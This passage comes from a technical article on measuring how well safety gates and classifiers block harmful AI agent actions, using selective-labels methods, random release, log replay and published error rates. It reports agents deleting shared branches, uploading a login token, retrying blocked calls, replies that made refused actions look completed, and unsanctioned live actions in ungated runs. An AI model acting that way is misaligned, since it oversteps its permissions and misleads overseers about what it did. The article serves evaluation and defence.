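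Tests of a gate's judgment need new tasks as well. Demirkiran and Ernstberger (2026), in *Shortcut Sensitivity in Agent-Safety Evaluations*, studied 1,220 agent actions that the creators of a dataset had labelled safe or unsafe. They built a predictor that uses only the tool's name and gives each action the most common label for that tool. Its F1 score, which combines the share of flagged actions that are unsafe with the share of unsafe actions that it flags, was 0.901 when the training and test actions came from the same four domains. On a domain left out of its training, the score fell to 0.495, barely above the 0.448 for flagging every action. A gate that relied only on tool names could therefore score very well on the original test and be almost useless with new tools.

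The unit a test counts can have a similar effect. On a second dataset, Demirkiran and Ernstberger found that the F1 score of a guard model called TS-Guard fell from 0.902 to 0.719 when they weighted every interaction equally instead of every step, even though the guard's decisions were the same. Harmful interactions had about seven steps each and harmless ones fewer than two, so counting steps gave the harmful ones more weight. An experimenter should therefore choose the unit, such as an action, a run or a customer, before looking at the results, and use it in every arm.

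## Gates in live use, where the blocked action's result is never seen

An experimenter with a benchmark can run a task again with the gate off, but a company with real customers handles each request once. If its gate blocks a refund, nobody sees what the refund would have led to, so the company can't tell from its own records whether the block prevented a loss or stopped a legitimate refund.

### Selective labels

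Courts have the same problem, since they learn whether a defendant comes back for his hearing only if a judge released him before trial. Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues called this the selective labels problem in 2017, because the judges' decisions select which cases get a label, meaning a known outcome. Lenders likewise see defaults only on loans they have made. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) points out that loan applicants also affect the selection, since they can turn down the terms.

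*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) writes the problem as

Y = Z × Y*,

where Y* is the true outcome, Z is 1 if the decision allows anyone to see it and 0 if not, and Y is what the records contain. For a gate, let Y* be 1 if an action would cause harm, and let Z be 1 if the gate allows it. Every blocked action then has Y = 0, exactly like a harmless action that went ahead. A gate that blocks only disasters and a gate that blocks only good work leave the same record.

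Suppose an agent proposes 20,000 actions in a month. The gate blocks 1,000 of them, and 30 of the other 19,000 turn out to be harmful. Anywhere from none to all of the 1,000 blocked actions could have been harmful, so the gate caught between 0% and 97% of the harmful actions (1,000 of 1,030). Counting blocks can't narrow that range. If blocks rise to 2,000 the next month, the agent may have become worse, the gate may have become stricter, or the agent may be retrying blocked calls more often.

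Researchers try to narrow such ranges by comparing cases that have no known outcome with similar cases that do. According to *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, two assumptions together are enough for a single answer:

- **Missing at random.** Among cases that look the same in the records, the decision does not depend on the true outcome.
- **Overlap.** Every kind of case has some chance of a known outcome.

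Human decisions can break both assumptions. Judges probably rely on information that is missing from the records, so the defendants they release may differ from detained defendants who look similar in the records. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) adds that some offenders may not be eligible for bail, so nobody like them is ever released. A gate made of fixed rules uses no hidden information, because the company can record all its inputs. But it blocks every cancellation that its rules forbid, so no similar cancellations go ahead for comparison.

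Another method compares strict and lenient judges. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) describes research on courts that assign cases almost at random, so that both kinds of judge see similar defendants. A company could likewise assign sessions at random to a strict or a lenient version of its gate. Suppose each version checks 10,000 proposals. The lenient one blocks 500 and misses 100 harmful actions, while the strict one blocks 800 and misses 70. The strict gate's 300 extra blocks stopped 30 more harmful actions, so about 10% of those extra blocks were right. This estimate assumes that the strict gate also blocks everything the lenient one would, and it doesn't cover the 500 actions that both would block.

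The company could also fill in the missing outcomes by judgment. Some researchers assume that a case would have turned out badly if several experts consistently reject it. This assumption is reasonable when experienced people judge independently, but three language models that all object to a deletion may share the same mistake. *Confronting Label Indeterminacy in Automated Bail Decisions* (2026) warns that every method of filling in such outcomes depends on unverifiable assumptions.

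### Four ways to study blocked actions

Researchers who study bail usually have to work with past records. A company controls its own gate, so it can also collect or approximate some of the missing outcomes.

| Method | What it measures | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Log verdicts without blocking | The result of every flagged action | What the agent would do after a block |
| Release a random share of flagged actions | The share of flags that are right, and the effect of a block | Actions too dangerous to release |
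| Replay ungated logs through the gate | How often the gate would fire, and on what | What the agent would do after a block |
| Run the blocked action on a copy | The action's immediate effect on the copied system | Effects on people and outside systems |

#### Logging verdicts without blocking

*Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (Hong, She and colleagues, 2026) tested gates made of fixed rules. The tasks came from a benchmark for voice assistants in cars, a benchmark for assistants that handle medical records, and the airline domain of τ²-bench. The rules rejected forbidden calls in the gated arm. In the ungated arm, they still checked every call but only logged the violations.

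| Tasks and model | Ungated runs with a violation | Success, ungated | Success, gated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline, GPT-4o | 52% | 36% | 48% |
| Airline, GPT-5 | 20% | 68% | 70% |
| Car assistant, GPT-5 | 21% | 59% | 72% |
| Medical records, GPT-5 | 23% | 59% | 67% |

Only the gains on the car and medical tasks were statistically significant. The logs would have been a poor guide to the size of the gains. With GPT-5, about a fifth of the runs contained a violation on both the airline and the car tasks, but the gate raised the success rate by 2 points on the airline tasks and 13 on the car tasks. Blocking a violation may not make a run succeed, because the agent may fail for other reasons or may not recover after the block. Breaking a rule also does not always cause harm.

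Logging a gate's verdict can require information that an ungated agent never provides. For example, the gated cancellation tool needs the customer's ID to check who owns the ticket, but the ordinary tool does not take it. Hong and colleagues therefore paused the run, returned to the point before the call and asked the model to repeat the call with the extra field. They then resumed the run with the original call, so the check did not affect the agent. In 10% of GPT-5's airline runs, the model did not reproduce the call, so the verdict remained unknown.

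In live use, logging lets every flagged action take effect. This adds no harm if the company is trying out a gate on an agent it already runs without one. Switching an existing gate to logging is riskier, because the harmful actions it used to block would now go ahead. Flags later in a session are also hard to interpret, since a block at the first flag would have changed what followed.

#### Releasing a random share

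Suppose the company in the example lets a random 5% of its 1,000 flagged actions through, all of them low-stakes. Of these 50 actions, 12 turn out to be harmful. So about 24% of the flags are right, with a 95% interval of about 14% to 37%.

Applying this rate to all 1,000 flags gives about 240 harmful actions. Adding the 30 that the gate missed brings the total to about 270, so the gate flagged 240/270 = 89% of the harmful actions the agent proposed. The interval for this figure is about 83% to 93%, while the block count alone allowed anything from 0% to 97%. Because the flagged actions that go ahead are chosen at random, the missing-at-random and overlap assumptions both hold by design.

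By this estimate, about 760 of the 1,000 flags are on good actions and 240 are on harmful ones. If a blocked good action is lost completely, blocking is worthwhile when the harm from one harmful action is more than 760/240 ≈ 3.2 times the value of one good action. The interval for this break-even ratio is about 1.7 to 6.0.

In this example, the company let through 12 harmful actions to get its answer. Narrowing the interval to about five points either side would take some 280 releases, of which about 67 would be harmful. Random release is therefore suitable only for actions that are easy to correct, such as archiving the wrong file or paying a small refund in error. It can't show how often the gate is right to block mass deletions if the company never releases any.

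The company can release a larger share of the safest actions if it corrects for this afterwards. Suppose it releases 8% of 600 flagged file edits, of which 6 prove harmful, and 2% of 400 flagged emails, of which 4 prove harmful. The raw share is 10 of 56, or 18%. But each released edit stands for 12.5 flagged edits and each released email for 50 flagged emails, so the correct estimate is

6/0.08 + 4/0.02 = 275 harmful actions, or 27.5% of the flags.

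As with a random gate, the random choice should stay the same if the agent repeats a proposal.

Random release can also measure what happens after a block. Suppose the company decides at random, once per session, whether to release flagged actions, then checks whether each customer's problem was eventually solved. If it was solved in 66% of the blocked sessions and 60% of the released ones, blocking raised the success rate by an estimated 6 points in sessions where the gate fired, including the effect of everything the agent did in response to the block. However, with only 50 released sessions, the difference has a standard error of about 7 points, so detecting an effect of this size would take many more releases.

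#### Replaying ungated logs

Replaying recorded runs through a gate causes no new harm because the agent has already acted. Zhang and colleagues replayed ungated airline runs through their rules, which would have fired in 24 of 100 runs with Qwen3-235B and 7 of 200 with Qwen3.6-35B. When they switched the gate on, it fired in 24 of 100 and 10 of 200 runs respectively, so the replay predicted well how often the gate would fire.

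It was less accurate about the number of blocks. In the ungated runs, the larger model made 26 forbidden changes and the smaller one made 7, but the working gate blocked 33 calls from the larger model and 12 from the smaller one. Agents that try again after a block would produce this pattern, although some of the difference could be chance.

Researchers can also use a replay to look for false blocks. Zhang and colleagues ran the 49 database changes from the benchmark's reference solutions through the gate in order, and it blocked none of them. But in one gated run, it blocked a call that appears in a reference solution. The reference solution upgrades a basic-economy ticket before changing the flight, but the agent tried to change the flight first, which the policy forbids.

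The same researchers also tested a gate on office projects, such as choosing a supplier and placing an order. When the gate did not tell Qwen3.6-35B about a refusal in the same turn, the agent's replies made 70 of 86 refused actions look completed. When it gave notice immediately, this happened with none of 89 refused actions. A replay would not distinguish these two versions of the gate, because it checks only what the gate would block. In a version of the test with working tools, the agent tried again in 22 of the 29 turns in which the gate refused a call. A replay can help estimate the value of the blocked action, but it leaves out the value of whatever the agent does instead.

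Zhang and colleagues did not test doing nothing, but they report that 24 of their 50 airline tasks require no change to the database. Doing nothing should therefore score at most 48%, and less if some of those tasks also require the agent to give the customer information. Qwen3-235B scored 39% without the gate and 54% with it, so the gate may have taken the agent from worse than doing nothing to better.

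A replay can also recalculate the final result. Luo, Li and colleagues (2026) did this in *LiveOption* for eight language models trading options, which are contracts that give their owner the right to buy or sell shares at a fixed price. The models traded around companies' earnings announcements and in options that expired the same day. Sometimes a model sent the order to close a position twice, and the second order opened the opposite position. The guard in the replay blocks that second order. Luo and colleagues kept all the models' decisions fixed, reversed the blocked trades at the recorded prices and refunded the fees.

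The guard changed no model's average return by more than 0.30 percentage points. The worst episode's return stayed the same in 15 of the 16 combinations of model and task, and improved from −7.4% to −4.6% in the other. The effect was small partly because the guard had something to block in only 102 of 1,571 episodes (6.5%). An agent that never trades has a return of zero on these tasks, and every model that averaged less than that without the guard still did with it.

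Luo and colleagues note that the replay does not model how agents would respond to a rejected order. An agent that had opened a position by accident might notice it and trade to close it. The replay keeps those later trades even though the guard has removed the position that prompted them. With a working guard, the agent would have seen the rejection and an account without that position, and might have traded differently. The true effect could therefore be larger or smaller than the replay's estimate, or have the opposite sign.

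#### Running the blocked action on a copy

If the company can copy the system that the gate protects, it can run the blocked action on the copy and inspect the result. The simulation gates in the chemical plant and distillation studies did this before each decision. To study a gate in live use, the company can run the test after the block, so the test doesn't delay anyone.

How much the copy can show depends on the action. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* lists incidents with its coding agents. One agent misread an instruction and deleted branches (separate lines of work) from a shared code repository. Another tried to restructure a production database, and a third uploaded an engineer's login token to an internal computing cluster. Running the first two actions on copies of the repository and database would show which branches disappeared and what broke. But a copy of the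 cluster could only show that the token arrived, not whether anyone would have misused it.

Copies also go out of date. A deletion that is harmless in last night's copy may destroy a file that someone created on the real system this morning. Emails and payments are even harder to test, because they must not leave the copy and much of their effect depends on how the recipient would have reacted. The copy should also contain no working passwords, because a command run there could use them to reach the real system.

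### What developers publish about their gates

By default, Claude Code asks the user for permission before it runs a command or changes a file. Anthropic found that users accept 93% of these requests, and that people who see many of them stop paying close attention. In auto mode, a classifier built on a second language model decides instead. It makes a quick check, then a slower one on whatever the quick check flags. The table gives Anthropic's published error rates.

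| Test actions | Error | Quick check alone | Both checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls by employees' agents | False blocks | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted | Misses | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data | Misses | 1.8% | 5.7% |

These are verdicts on single actions, so they don't show how a gated or ungated run would have ended. A reader also can't work out what share of the blocks are correct without knowing how often the agent proposes dangerous actions. Suppose one call in 1,000 is dangerous. In 100,000 calls, the classifier would stop 83 of the 100 dangerous ones and about 400 harmless ones, so 17% of its blocks would be correct. The share would be 68% if one call in 100 were dangerous, and 2% if one in 10,000 were. Releasing a random sample of the blocked actions could measure this share directly.

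The 17% miss rate comes from only 52 actions, so its 95% interval runs from roughly 9% to 30%. The sample also has a selective-labels problem, because Anthropic collected the actions from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it later. Dangerous actions that nobody noticed are not in the sample, and the classifier may also be more likely to miss them.

A false block usually does little harm in this design. The agent receives the reason and an instruction to look for a safer way, and Anthropic says it usually finds one. After three blocks in a row or 20 in total, the software hands over to the user, or ends the process if no user is present. A false block that ends an overnight job does more harm than one that leads to a single retry, but both count equally toward the 0.4% figure.

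An outside test, summarised in BestHub's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, found much higher error rates than Anthropic did. It used 128 scenarios based on four maintenance tasks, such as restarting a service. Auto mode let through 115 of 142 dangerous actions (81.0%) and blocked 22 of 111 harmless ones (19.8%). A language model labelled the actions, with some human verification. The figures are not directly comparable with Anthropic's, partly because many of the actions never reached the classifier. Among the 160 that did, the classifier let through 70.3% of the dangerous ones. The scenarios also varied in how specific the request was and how much damage the action could do, so they may contain far more borderline cases than ordinary work does.

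Anthropic has also compared its classifier with human approval, in an experiment reported in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. 1,053 paid testers worked on a coding task, and at one point a clearly dangerous command replaced an ordinary permission request. The testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands and auto mode caught 89%. The gap is far too large to be chance, but the testers were not working on their own projects and had less to lose than a developer whose files are at risk. The experiment helps a company choose between the two gates, but it does not show how either would change the outcome of a whole task.

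Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* reports that one customer's developers found a denial in roughly 10% of their session transcripts, and calls this "evidence the classifier is doing real work". But false blocks alone could produce that figure. If the classifier wrongly blocks 0.4% of harmless calls, a session with 26 such calls has a 1 − 0.996²⁶ ≈ 10% chance of at least one false block. The customer also reports fewer interruptions than with manual approval, which is a benefit but not evidence that the classifier prevented harm.

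| Published figures | Gated arm | Ungated arm | Doing nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's error rates | Verdicts on single actions | None | None |
| Outside test summarised by BestHub | Verdicts on single actions | None | None |
| Anthropic's experiment with testers | Two gates, one dangerous command per session | None | None |
| Customer's session transcripts | Firing share | None | None |

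For a company considering a coding agent, doing nothing usually means that its developers keep writing and running the code themselves. None of these figures shows whether the gated agent is better than that. Anthropic calls auto mode a substantial improvement on running the agent with no permission checks. This is very likely true for safety, since without checks every dangerous action the agent proposes will run, but the size of the improvement depends on how often it proposes them.

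### The danger of the ungated arm

Running the agent ungated to get the missing comparison can itself do harm, and the more harm the gate prevents, the more dangerous this is. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute carried out runs with internet access on and classifiers off, and recorded 19 unsanctioned live actions in 10 of 122 runs (8%, with an interval from about 4% to 14%). Doing nothing would have produced none. To calculate a gate effect, an experimenter would also need runs with the classifiers on under the same conditions.

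An experimenter can reset a test database after a bad run, but can't undo an action on someone else's computer. The owner of that computer never agreed to take part in the test. An ungated arm therefore needs a barrier that does not depend on the gate or on the agent's good behaviour:

- The network should have no route to the real internet, and the agent should have no means of changing this.
- Imitation services should take the place of websites, email and payment systems.
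- Accounts and passwords should be fake and work nowhere else.
- Each run should use a fresh machine that the experimenter deletes afterwards.

The barrier has to be the same in every arm, and the experimenter has to count attempts to cross it. Suppose an ungated agent tries to attack an outside server in ten runs and the barrier stops it each time, while the gated agent never gets as far as trying. If the scoring program counts only completed attacks, both arms score zero and the gate appears useless. The program should count each attempt as a harmful action and end the run at that point, because whatever the agent does next would depend on a barrier that does not exist in live use.

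Isolation makes a test less realistic. An agent that needs a website it can't reach will fail in both arms, which may hide part of the gate's effect. Recorded copies of the relevant pages can solve this for simple lookups, but not for tasks that depend on a live service. If a test needs live access, the experimenter should allow only the services it requires, have someone watch the runs, and end the test at the first unsanctioned action. At the rate in the Institute's runs, that would happen after about 12 runs on average. Stopping so early leaves a poor estimate of how often the agent misbehaves, but the experimenter can get a better one in isolation without putting anyone else at risk.
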